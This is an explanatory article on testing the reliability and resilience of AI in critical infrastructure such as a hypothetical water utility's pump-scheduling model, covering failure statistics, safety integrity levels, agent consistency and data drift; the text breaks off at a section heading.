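# Reliability and resilience testing of AI in critical infrastructure, and its relation to cyber assurance

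## AI in essential services and the terms used to test it

Critical infrastructure means the systems that deliver services a society cannot do without, such as power, water, transport, communications and payments. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn’t Have to Break Things* gives the US definition as systems, networks and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would significantly affect national security, economic stability, public health or safety.

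Operators of critical infrastructure increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, find failing equipment and advise on how to run the plant. Engineers can test such AI for reliability, meaning how often it does its task correctly, and they can test whether the service continues when the AI makes a mistake or stops. Cyber assurance, the established practice of showing that a system resists attack, overlaps with both kinds of test but does not replace either. Testing AI is difficult largely because a trained model's behaviour comes from data, whereas conventional control software follows rules that an engineer wrote and can inspect. The model is correct only some proportion of the time, and that proportion can fall as conditions change.

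### Operational technology and business IT

Infrastructure operators run two kinds of computing systems. Business IT handles email, billing, payroll and customer records. Operational technology (OT) monitors or controls physical equipment such as valves, breakers, signals and pumps. A fault in business IT usually damages information or costs money, while a fault in OT can release water, cut power or stop trains. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) contrasts a bank whose faulty model sends a customer an unneeded fraud alert with a utility whose faulty control system leaves homes without power or water. This comparison captures the typical case, although a failure in payments can also stop ordinary life.

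OT also has tighter timing requirements than office systems and often runs on old equipment that lacks standard data formats. Nine government agencies warned in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that both make AI harder to add. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and partners from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

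The worked example is an invented water company. Its pumps lift treated water to a hilltop reservoir, which feeds the town by gravity. The town uses 12,000 cubic metres a day, and a full reservoir holds 3,000 cubic metres above the level at which taps begin to lose pressure. Every five minutes, a trained model takes in the reservoir level, recent flows, the weather forecast and the price of electricity, and recommends pump settings. It makes 288 recommendations a day, or 105,120 a year. Each one takes effect unless the operator on duty overrides it. Before the company bought the model, its controllers followed a fixed rule that started the pumps at one reservoir level and stopped them at a higher one.

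### Where AI sits, from field devices to the office

Engineers often describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which arranges devices in levels from the machinery up to the head office. CISA and its partners used those levels to map established and potential uses of AI. The right-hand column below adds the water company.

| Purdue level | Typical equipment | Use of AI | In the water company |
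|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations | Level sensor, flow meters, pump motors |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a safe state | Controller that starts and stops the pumps |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room displays and supervisory control systems | Early signs of equipment faults | Operator's screen |
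| 3: site-wide supervision | Stores of past readings, site management systems | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators | Pump-scheduling model |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and agents for workflow; analysis of OT and IT data together | Billing, email, maintenance planning |

Predictive models dominate levels 0 to 3. Language models mostly stay at levels 4 and 5, sometimes working on data the operator has exported from the OT network. The level shows where software sits, not how much it can do. The pump model is nominally a level 3 adviser, but it is close to being a controller because its recommendations take effect by default. Reviewing them all would mean an operator judging 144 in a twelve-hour shift. CISA and its partners advise particular caution with AI that directly influences control, since a problem can escalate before anyone notices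 it.

An AI component is a trained model and its surrounding software, which together form one part of a larger service. Three kinds matter most here. A predictive machine-learning model learns a relation from past data, such as the one between temperature and water demand, and applies it to new readings. A large language model produces text in reply to a prompt, and its developers usually build in some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. An agent uses one or more models to choose actions and then carries them out. Predictive tools have long been used in infrastructure. Participants in a 2024 workshop at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said these tools had been used for years in cyber defence and business work, and that generative AI was the new development.

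"Probabilistic" therefore has two meanings. It can mean that a model's output varies from one run to the next, as a language model's may. It can also mean that engineers have to describe a model with probabilities because they can't predict every input that will produce a bad answer. The pump model probably returns identical settings for identical readings, but it is probabilistic in the second sense because nobody can list in advance which of the many possible combinations of level, flow, weather and price will cause a bad answer. Traditional statistical models have some of the same problem, but they rest on stated assumptions about the data that an engineer can check. In September 2026 the UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* acknowledged that many regulatory frameworks in energy date from a time of static, deterministic systems.

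An AI component can cause harm even if it does not control machinery. *AI Reg Lab* (2026), from Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, describes a pilot in which an energy company and its innovation partner proposed using generative AI to classify old asset records and fill gaps in them, partly with synthetic data. Such a system would not operate any equipment, but a wrong record could send a maintenance crew to the wrong transformer or leave one that needs work off next year's list.

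### The terms, applied to the pump model

Reliability is the probability that a system does its task correctly over a stated period or number of uses, under stated conditions. A reliability figure means little without the period. Suppose the company's engineers, looking back with full data, would reject one recommendation in a thousand. The model is then 99.9% reliable per recommendation but gives about 105 wrong settings a year. If the errors are independent, it has a 75% chance of getting through a day without one and a 13% chance of getting through a week.

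The errors are probably not independent, because neighbouring recommendations draw on nearly the same readings. If the same 105 errors came in runs of twelve, they would amount to about nine bad hours a year, and nearly every day would be free of errors. The bunching matters more to the town than the number of errors, because a wrong setting that leaves the pumps off for five minutes drains about 42 cubic metres from the reservoir, while a run of twelve drains 500, a sixth of the reserve.

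Robustness is how well a system performs when its inputs or conditions differ from those expected. For example, a flow meter might drop half its readings, or a heatwave might push demand beyond anything in the training data. The model might get 99.9% of settings right in an ordinary March but only 95% in such a week, which would mean 14 wrong settings a day.

Resilience is the ability of the service as a whole to withstand a failure, keep its essential output going and recover. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) help distinguish it from robustness in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, where they argue that AI designed for uncertainty that statistics can represent struggles with cascading failures and with crises outside its training assumptions. A storm that cuts off the power supply, sensor links and telephones in one night is one example. Making the model more robust would help very little. The company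 needs a fallback, which is the simpler automation or manual procedure that takes over when the AI component is out of use. Here the fallback is the old start-stop rule or, if the level sensor has also failed, staff at the pumps.

Functional safety concerns physical harm. CISA and its partners reserve the word "safety" for this meaning because OT can injure people and damage property. For the pump model, the hazard might be a setting that raises pressure until a main bursts. A separate pressure switch that stops the pumps whatever the model recommends would keep the plant safe even if the model were poor, but it would interrupt pumping. AI researchers use "safety" far more loosely, and the CSET workshop found that ambiguity between AI safety and AI security was already hindering risk management.

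Security means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and the systems that hold it. An intruder who alters a model's training data attacks integrity, and one who blocks access to its server attacks availability.

Unlike the other terms, assurance refers to justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system has some property. The pump model could be highly reliable and still lack assurance if nobody kept the records to prove it. Cyber assurance is the branch concerned with resistance to attack, and it draws on audits, certification, technical testing and monitoring.

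A system can be secure but unreliable. Suppose the company's security is faultless: the network is properly segmented, only authorised staff can reach the model, and hired testers fail to break in. The model is still wrong 3% of the time, or about 3,150 times a year, and its bad settings are delivered even though every security control is working. A clean penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) gives no information about this fault.

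Suppose the model improves until it errs once in 10,000 recommendations, so that wrong settings add up to less than an hour a year. Over the same period, the company deletes the old start-stop rule, and the staff who could run the pumps by hand retire. CISA and its partners list this loss of manual skill among the risks of dependence on AI. One evening the model's server fails while the pumps are off, and they stay off because the controllers hold the last setting they received. The town draws 500 cubic metres an hour on average, so the reserve lasts six hours. The model would have earned top marks on an accuracy test the day before, but the company lacked resilience, and only a trial with the model switched off would have shown this.

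A silent error, a wrong output from a system that is running normally and raises no alarm, is the hardest to catch. Suppose the level sensor freezes at a healthy reading while demand runs 5% above the forecast, so the pumps fall short by 600 cubic metres a day. Each recommendation arrives on time and within the usual range, and the low-level alarm does not sound because it reads the same frozen sensor. After five days and 1,440 plausible settings, the reserve is gone. The ability to override the system does not help because the operator sees no reason to use it, though checking a second gauge would have revealed the fault on the first day. If an attacker had frozen the reading on purpose, the pumps would have behaved the same way, and staff who saw only the falling reservoir could not have told whether they had a security incident or a broken sensor.

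### How far operators use AI

In 2025, 34% of electricity and utilities companies in the EU used at least one AI technology, compared with 20% of all businesses, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, which uses data from Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency. Transport and storage were among the sectors generally below 12%. AI use among utilities appears to have grown steeply since 2021, when it was 9% in electricity, gas and water supply according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises*, but the two sector groupings may not match.

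These figures include any use of AI within a firm, so a utility that sorts customer emails with AI counts the same as one that lets AI set its pumps. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that the figures cover businesses with ten or more employees and that the most common use across the whole economy was analysing written language.

Industry surveys come closer to operations and report much higher figures. S&P Global (2026) surveyed staff at utilities and oil and gas companies, and found that 35% described generative AI as fully integrated across their organisation and 27% described agents that way. Many respondents may have been thinking of office work, since the most popular general use was summarising documents and only 23% described pattern recognition, an older technology in control rooms, as fully integrated. Among industry-specific uses, 75%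 of utilities reported predictive maintenance and 74% reported demand forecasting. The published account gives no sample size. Respondents classed 34% of projects as terminated, including 9% that their organisations withdrew after deployment.

Deloitte's April 2026 survey of 60 investor-owned US utilities found that every respondent was piloting or deploying traditional AI, 68% generative AI and 38% agents, according to T&D World's article *Deloitte*. Each figure combines pilots and deployments, so the survey cannot show how many of these utilities would be affected if the AI stopped.

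Claims about autonomy need similar care. About a quarter of the projects in the S&P Global survey aimed eventually to reach full autonomy, with AI acting without human intervention. The UK government's *Interim AI adoption plan* lists automatic execution of grid functions among the capabilities that are "neither mature nor commonplace anywhere in the world today".

Estimates of AI use in the water sector differ widely. Xylem, a company that sells digital water systems, put AI use at around 15% of large water utilities worldwide and forecast 30% by 2026, a figure that Gadget's *Water management needs AI* repeats. In August 2026, WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* called adoption "almost nonexistent", based on a survey of 100 professionals about managing pipes and plant. A seller's forecast and a small survey on a narrower topic are both weak evidence, and neither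 reports AI use in pump control separately. The American Water Works Association (AWWA) asked about expectations and policies instead. Of its respondents, 56% expected some benefit from generative AI, and 49% had no policy governing AI use.

Computer Weekly reports a survey of 600 cyber security professionals in UK infrastructure organisations, commissioned by the security firm Bridewell, in which 36% of organisations used AI to automate their response to incidents. This figure covers AI used to protect a service and does not show whether AI also helps to run it.

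No public source gives the share of essential services that depend on an AI component in operation, which is the figure an assessor would most want. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure*, a project with the UK's AI Security Institute, reports "limited visibility" of where and how operators deploy AI, how dependent they have become on it, and whether they have adequate safeguards. The project is building a monitoring framework from detailed evidence on energy and water, with further analysis of food and telecommunications. The framework distinguishes between an organisation's exposure to AI, the sources of fragility that come with it, and the maturity of the measures against them.

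Some operators may not know which AI components their own sites contain. In the S&P Global survey, 46% of respondents had acquired AI as an upgrade or add-on to an application they already owned, and 45% as part of hardware. A water company could acquire a second AI component through a routine pump-controller replacement without anyone deciding to adopt one. CISA and its partners therefore tell operators to inventory their AI components and everything that relies on them, which has to be done before any test.

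## What tests can show about a system that sometimes fails

Once the water company has listed its AI components, it can ask whether the pump model is reliable enough to keep. A single wrong setting usually does little damage before the next recommendation replaces it. The company therefore counts only harmful recommendations, meaning settings that would cost customers their water pressure or damage a pump if nobody overrode them. Its target is at most one a year. With 105,120 recommendations a year, that allows a failure probability of about 0.0000095 per recommendation.

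### How many clean trials a claim needs

Let p be the probability that one recommendation is harmful. The probability that n recommendations in a row are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided that each has the same chance of going wrong and that no outcome affects another. A model with a large p would probably not get through a long trial without a failure. After a clean trial, the tester therefore looks for the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

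(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is −2.996, so n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the pump model, 3/p is about 315,000 trials, or three years of operation without one harmful recommendation. A month of 8,640 recommendations with none harmful would rule out only rates above about 36 harmful recommendations a year.

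If the trial produces one failure, n must be large enough that a model exactly on the target would have only a 5% chance of failing at most once. The equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, and n rises to about 4.74/p, or 4.7 years. With two failures, it is about 6.3 years. The company should fix the length of the trial in advance. If it plans to stop after three years without a failure but continue to 4.7 years after a single failure, a model exactly on the target can pass in two ways, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

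Here, "95% confidence" means that software worse than the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing every test, which is the classical sense described by Salako and Zhao (2022) in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. It does not mean that the model has a 95% probability of meeting the target. Even a model that meets the target may cause harm in a given year. If it causes harm once a year on average, it has only a 37% chance of getting through any given year without harm.

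Good models can also fail the trial. A model that causes harm once every three years on average is three times better than the target, yet it has only a 37% chance of going three years without causing harm. Even a model that causes harm once a decade would fail about a quarter of the time. To be fairly sure of passing, the company needs a model far better than the target.

### Four assumptions behind the count

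The calculation assumes that the trial contains the same situations as real use, in the same proportions. Engineers call this mix the operational profile. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) requires the tester to generate each test case with the same probability that it has in operation. The pump model's earlier error rates were one in 1,000 in normal weather and one in 20 in a heatwave. If heatwaves fill 2% of the year, or about one week, the model is wrong about twice in 1,000 overall, and half of its errors fall in that week. A test on data from March, when there are no heatwaves, would find only about half the true error rate. If heatwaves grew to 6% of the year, the overall rate would about double with no change to the model.

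A tester can run extra heatwave cases and then weight the results by how often heatwaves occur. This gives better evidence about rare conditions, but the final figure is only as accurate as the estimate of their frequency. It is also of little use for predicting failures under attack, because an attacker can choose the inputs most likely to cause them. A supplier's figures from another utility have a similar weakness. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warned in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that engineers could not convert a test result from one environment into a prediction for another.

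The second assumption, that trials are independent, is false for live operation, where errors in neighbouring recommendations tend to cluster. Salako and Zhao give more general reasons why software failures cluster. Conditions can keep a system in a range of inputs that it handles badly, or one failure can corrupt the software's internal state and make the next more likely.

A model that the statistician Klotz published in 1973 describes how failures cluster. Its added parameter, λ, is the probability that a failure follows a failure. When λ equals p, the overall probability of failure, the trials are independent. When λ is larger, the number of clean trials needed rises from about 3/p to about 3/(p(1 − λ)). If harmful recommendations come in runs that average twelve and last an hour, λ is 11/12 and the pump model needs 36 clean years instead of three. Three clean years still limit bad hours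 to about one a year, but that hour could contain twelve harmful recommendations.

The company could instead test the model offline, on moments drawn at random from the operational profile. These draws would be independent even though bad moments cluster in real time. But a year of records contains only 105,120 readings, many of them nearly identical, so a large share of the 315,000 cases would have to come from a simulator. The tester would then need evidence that the simulator produces realistic cases in realistic proportions.

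All the trials must also test the same system. If the company retrains the model every month, no version makes more than about 9,000 live recommendations. The company can add up failure-free months across versions only if it can argue that each version is at least as good as the one before. Littlewood and Strigini noted that repairs to ordinary software pose the same difficulty, because a fix can introduce a new fault of any size and only another long run without failure can restore confidence. Even without retraining, a model can lose accuracy through drift as the town's demand changes.

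A person or system, which software testers call the oracle, must also decide whether each recommendation was harmful. If the oracle catches only half of the harmful settings, the company needs six clean years instead of three. If it reads the same frozen level sensor as the model, it will miss every error from that cause, however many trials the company runs. An oracle that wrongly rejects one good recommendation in 10,000 would record more than 30 failures in 315,000 trials of a perfect model.

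An engineer spending two minutes on each of 315,000 recommendations would need 10,500 hours to review them all, or about six years of full-time work. Butler and Finelli (1993) noted in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that checking the answers often makes a test slower than the system's real operation. Reviewing their own earlier argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that fast computers now make very long simulated tests feasible. They added that doubts about the test equipment and the oracle used to check the answers then matter more than the number of trials.

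### Safety integrity levels and the reach of testing

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety systems built from electronics and software, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). It has one set of failure bands for functions that are rarely needed, such as the separate switch that stops the water company's pumps at dangerous pressure, and another for functions that act often or continuously. The table adds the amount of failure-free testing that would support the weaker end of each band at 95% confidence.

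| Level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean operation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

For a function that acts on demand, testing can demonstrate at least the weaker limit of each of the four bands, as long as engineers can stage realistic demands. Salako and Zhao cite the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, where assessors used a target of 10⁻⁴ for the probability of failure on demand of part of the protection system. Showing that this part meets the target at 99% confidence takes between 10,000 and 100,000 test demands. The formula above, with 0.01 in place of 0.05, gives about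 46,000.

Functions that act continuously are much harder to test, since testing a single system even to SIL 1 would take 34 years. The pump model's target of one harmful recommendation a year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, roughly eleven times the SIL 1 limit. The comparison only indicates scale, because the bands apply to dangerous failures of safety functions and the company does not use the pump model as a safety function. Still, it is a good reason to leave protection against burst mains to the pressure switch.

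According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, a paper from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly for validation at SIL 4, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The standard also recommends development practices that become stricter with each SIL. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of the standard still did not agree on what they could claim about a system's dependability from having followed those practices. A supplier's statement that it developed software to SIL 3 is therefore stronger evidence that it took care than that the software achieves a particular failure rate.

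Testing cannot show that a system meets the highest reliability requirements. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system whose permitted probability of failure was 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, or over a million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years to see a failure. Fixing bugs as they appeared would not make such testing practical. Extrapolating from six experimental programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that the last bug testers would need to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

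They allowed an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough even for the flight requirement. At the same speed, a computer could run all 315,000 trials of the pump model in under nine hours. But testing a model that acts every five minutes against the flight requirement would still take about 380 years at that speed.

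Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by calculating the chance that a system with no recorded failures will keep working. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for a time t₀ without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving a further time t. After three years without failure, the pump model would have a 75% chance of surviving another year and an even chance of surviving another three. To have an even chance of surviving the next billion hours, a system must already have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failure.

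Their data also showed diminishing returns from repair. Between the 40th and 130th failures of one command and control system, testing time rose almost twelvefold while the average time to failure rose less than fourfold. Early testing removes the bugs that cause failures most often. The remaining bugs take longer to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less.

Littlewood and Strigini denied having set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, though later writers credited them with one. They argued that the limit depends on the system, the evidence engineers can collect and the money available for testing. Sizewell B is an example of designing around such limits. Salako and Zhao report targets of 10⁻³ for its software-based primary system and 10⁻⁴ for its hardwired secondary one. Multiplied together, these give 10⁻⁷, the requirement that Littlewood and Strigini quote for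 the whole protection system. The multiplication is valid only if the two systems fail independently, which engineers have to argue for separately.

### Combining tests with earlier evidence

An assessor usually knows something about a system before the trial begins, such as how it performed elsewhere, and can use Bayesian inference to take that knowledge into account. The assessor chooses a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. The assessor can then state the probability that the failure rate meets the target, for example 95%. The classical calculation cannot give this probability.

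Most of the confidence in a very high reliability claim has to come from what the assessor believed before testing. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an assessor who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must practically believe the million-hour figure before the tests begin.

A full prior is also hard to justify, because it covers every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, needs only a partial statement of belief. For example, the water company's assessor might be 75% confident that the model's failure rate is no worse than a tenth of the permitted rate. Many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test, so the assessor can't gain from an optimistic choice.

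If the trial is clean, the least favourable prior places 75% of the assessor's belief exactly at a tenth of the permitted rate and the other 25% just beyond the permitted rate. Write θ for the prior confidence, ε for the better rate and p for the permitted rate. The confidence after n clean trials is then:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

To reach 95% confidence, the pump model needs ten months without a failure if θ is 90%, just over two years if θ is 75%, and 3.3 years if θ is 50%. The classical calculation, which uses no prior, requires less than 3.3 years.

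The saving depends entirely on the evidence for θ. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) lists successful operation in other environments, detailed analysis of the code and the quality of the development process as possible sources. Each is weaker evidence for a trained model. Another town has a different operational profile, and analysing the code reveals little about behaviour the model learned from data.

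A good development record is weaker evidence than people might expect. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has succeeded in all n previous projects, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good models in a row, there would still be a one in twelve chance that the eleventh falls short.

Conservative Bayesian inference also originally assumed independent tests. Salako and Zhao extended it to assessors who doubt this assumption and found, counterintuitively, that a longer record without observed failures can lower confidence. Suppose the assessor gives a 5% probability to extreme positive correlation, in which one success almost guarantees the next even though the model is poor. This might happen if the test cases were all too easy or the oracle never detected a failure. For the pump model with θ at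 75%, confidence under their method peaks at about 90% after three and a half years without an observed failure. It never reaches 95%, and it falls to 85% after ten such years and 67% after twenty.

Confidence falls because a perfect record is increasingly a sign that something is wrong with the test. Even at a tenth of the permitted rate, the model should cause harm about twice in twenty years. An assessor who assumes that the trials are independent would miss this problem, which is why Salako and Zhao conclude that this assumption can make reliability claims extremely optimistic.

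Confidence levels off instead of declining if the assessor has good reason to think that the system may have no faults. It levels off at about 94% for an assessor who is 75% sure the system is perfect and has the same 5% doubt. Such a belief may be reasonable for a simple reactor shutdown system. For autonomous vehicles, however, Salako and Zhao say that nobody can expect software built on machine learning to be free of faults. The same applies to the pump model.

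They also found that a few isolated failures can eventually support more confidence than none, because isolated failures are evidence that failures are not extremely clustered, although each additional failure greatly lengthens the testing required. The water company could address part of the doubt directly by slipping known bad recommendations into the trial and checking that the oracle catches them.

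Salako and Muhammad worked out the lowest probability, consistent with the assessor's beliefs, that software will handle a given number of future demands without failure. They emphasise that conservatism depends on the claim, since the least favourable prior for one claim may not be the least favourable for another. A calculation that supports "at most one harmful recommendation a year" therefore can't be reused to support "no harmful recommendation next summer".

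### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

A language model or an agent can also succeed at a task on one run and fail the same task on the next. Suppose the water company is choosing between two agents for planning maintenance, and each completes 90% of its test tasks on average. Agent A fails the same 10% of tasks on every run, while Agent B has a 90% chance of completing each task on any run. A single run through the tasks would give them about the same score.

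If the company picks one task at random and runs it eight times, agent A has a 90% chance of eight successes. Agent B has a chance of 0.9⁸, or 43%, if its runs are independent. Researchers call the probability that all k runs succeed pass^k, and the probability that at least one succeeds pass@k. Over eight runs, agent B's pass^k is 43% and its pass@k is 99.999999%. A supplier could truthfully quote either figure, so an operator needs to know which measure the supplier used.

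The two agents need different remedies. A majority vote over three independent runs would raise agent B's success rate from 90% to 97%. Voting would not help agent A, but engineers could find the tasks it fails and assign those tasks to people.

Like agent A, the pump model probably gives the same output each time it runs on the same reading. Running 1,000 recorded readings 315 times each would therefore produce 315,000 results but only 1,000 independent trials. Testers need to run a language model several times on each situation to see how its output varies, and they need just as many different situations as for the pump model.

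### What measurements of agents have found

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton measured this variation directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. One set, GAIA, has 165 general assistant tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. The other has 26 tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service in which agents issue refunds and change bookings.

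They ran each task five times and, where a model allowed it, set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero. Outcomes still varied, for reasons such as rounding in the arithmetic and changing server load. An operator therefore cannot assume that setting the temperature to zero makes a language model repeatable.

They scored outcome consistency by averaging (2q − 1)² over all tasks, where q is the success rate on each task. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Over many runs, agent A would score 1 and agent B would score 0.64, despite equal accuracy. Five runs are too few to judge a single task, since five successes out of five are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability as high as 45%. With so few runs, even an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead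 of 0. The scores are more useful as averages over many tasks, though they probably overstate the consistency of the least consistent agents.

Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all the models. Their measure of overall reliability combined consistency, robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates. It improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of solving a task.

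The researchers also introduced faults in tools and connections with a probability of 20%, changed data formats and reworded the instructions in five ways. Most models handled the faults and format changes well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. If this pattern holds in a control room, two operators who phrase the same request differently could get different results, and a test that used only one operator's wording would miss it.

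An agent could compensate for its errors if it could predict them. The researchers had each agent rate its confidence after each task. Stated confidence matched the average success rate more closely in recent models than in older ones. On GAIA, however, newer models were not noticeably better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, and some of the newest were worse. An operator who checked only low-confidence answers would still miss many errors.

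The researchers kept safety out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. They used another language model as the judge and found fewer rule violations in the latest models, few of them severe. The most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund.

The τ-bench tasks also show how much test results depend on the oracle. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. They found significantly higher accuracy on this corrected set than on the original. The agents' confidence also appeared better calibrated, because the faulty keys had caused some confident, correct answers to be marked wrong.

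These results are good evidence that accuracy and consistency can diverge, but they reveal little about any particular infrastructure system. Neither set contains operational technology, and the tests used only one software framework for each set and excluded attacks. Developers have since released newer models.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker run by the research organisation METR, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a given probability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80%. Requiring the higher success rate therefore shortened the task almost fourteenfold. METR has since lowered its estimates for recent models, so this ratio is approximate.

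Even an 80% success rate is far below what most operators would accept from a system that acts on its own. METR fits a curve to successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, and extending the February curve to 99% success would give a horizon of about nine seconds. That estimate is unreliable because so few results bear on that end of the curve. METR (2026) acknowledges that its tasks, which concern software engineering and research, include relatively few that the latest models can't complete. An operator that needs a 99% success rate would have to test the system on the operator's own tasks, and would need at least 300 independent successes in a row to support that rate at 95% confidence.

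## Keeping test results valid when data and models change

If the pump model passes its three-year trial, the result applies only to the model, the meters and the town as they were during those years. Afterwards, the company and its suppliers will change the model and the meters, and the town will change on its own. The company needs a way to detect when a result no longer applies and a routine for testing each new version.

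### Five changes that can void a result

The model's inputs can change from those in the trial. Suppose a new housing estate adds 1,500 cubic metres a day to the town's demand of 12,000. Morning flows are now often at levels that were rare in testing. This changes the operational profile, so the error rate measured in the trial no longer applies.

The correct output for a given input can also change while the inputs look normal. A worn pump might lift 540 cubic metres an hour at a setting that used to lift 600. Level, flow, weather and price stay within their usual ranges, but the model's usual setting leaves the reservoir 60 cubic metres short for every hour of pumping.

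When the operator retrains the model, the result is a new model that nobody has tested. If the new training data include the five days when the level sensor was stuck at a healthy reading, the model could learn that five days of under-pumping do no harm.

A vendor's update can do the same without the company's involvement. The pump model's supplier might ship a version that saves electricity by letting the reservoir fall further before the pumps start. Either setting would be defensible. But if the early-morning reserve fell from 3,000 to 2,000 cubic metres, the town would have four hours of water in a power cut instead of six.

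Finally, something connected to the model can change. Suppose a technician fits a new flow meter that reports litres per second instead of cubic metres per hour. The model then receives a flow of 500 cubic metres per hour as 139, and recommends settings suited to low night-time flow. With a language model, an edited prompt, a new tool or a refreshed set of documents can have a similar effect. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that such changes can alter a product's behaviour without any visible change to the surrounding application code.

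That framework calls the first of these changes data drift and reserves "concept drift" for a changed relation like the worn pump's. The survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) uses "concept drift" for both. If a supplier claims to "detect concept drift", the operator should ask which kind, because the two need different tests.

The pace of a change affects how easily a test can find it. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on supply chain forecasting, repeats a standard division of drift into four patterns. Drift is sudden when the new meter starts reporting and incremental when families move into the estate over a year. It is gradual when old and new conditions alternate for a time, for example if a factory runs a new night shift only on some days. It is recurring when conditions such as heatwaves return. A test that compares each month with the month before can miss a slow change,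 so the company should keep the trial period as a fixed reference. Recurring changes can cause problems after retraining, because a model retrained on twelve cool months may no longer perform well in hot ones.

### Testing whether the inputs have changed

Suppose the trial covered three Junes, or 90 days of demand figures, and the company wants to know whether this June's 30 days are different. It could use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions instead of averages. For each level of demand, an engineer calculates the share of days in each set with demand at or below that level. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares at any level.

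If demand was 12,000 cubic metres or less on 45 of the 90 earlier days, but on only 5 of this June's 30 days, the shares are 50% and 17%, a gap of 0.33. With no real change, a gap above 1.36 × √(1/90 + 1/30), or 0.29, would occur about 5% of the time. This June's gap is larger, so the test raises an alarm.

The 5% figure assumes that the days are independent, but warm days come in runs, so the true rate of false alarms is higher. Using every five-minute reading instead of daily totals makes the problem worse, because the formula would then treat a gap of only 1.7 percentage points as significant, although a shift that small might make no difference to the pumps. A company that tests four inputs every month at the 5% level also runs 48 tests a year, and should expect two or three false alarms even if nothing changes.

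An alarm shows only that the inputs have changed, and the model may still work well for the new estate. This test would also miss the worn pump, because the wear would not change the distributions of weather, price or demand.

### Testing whether errors have increased

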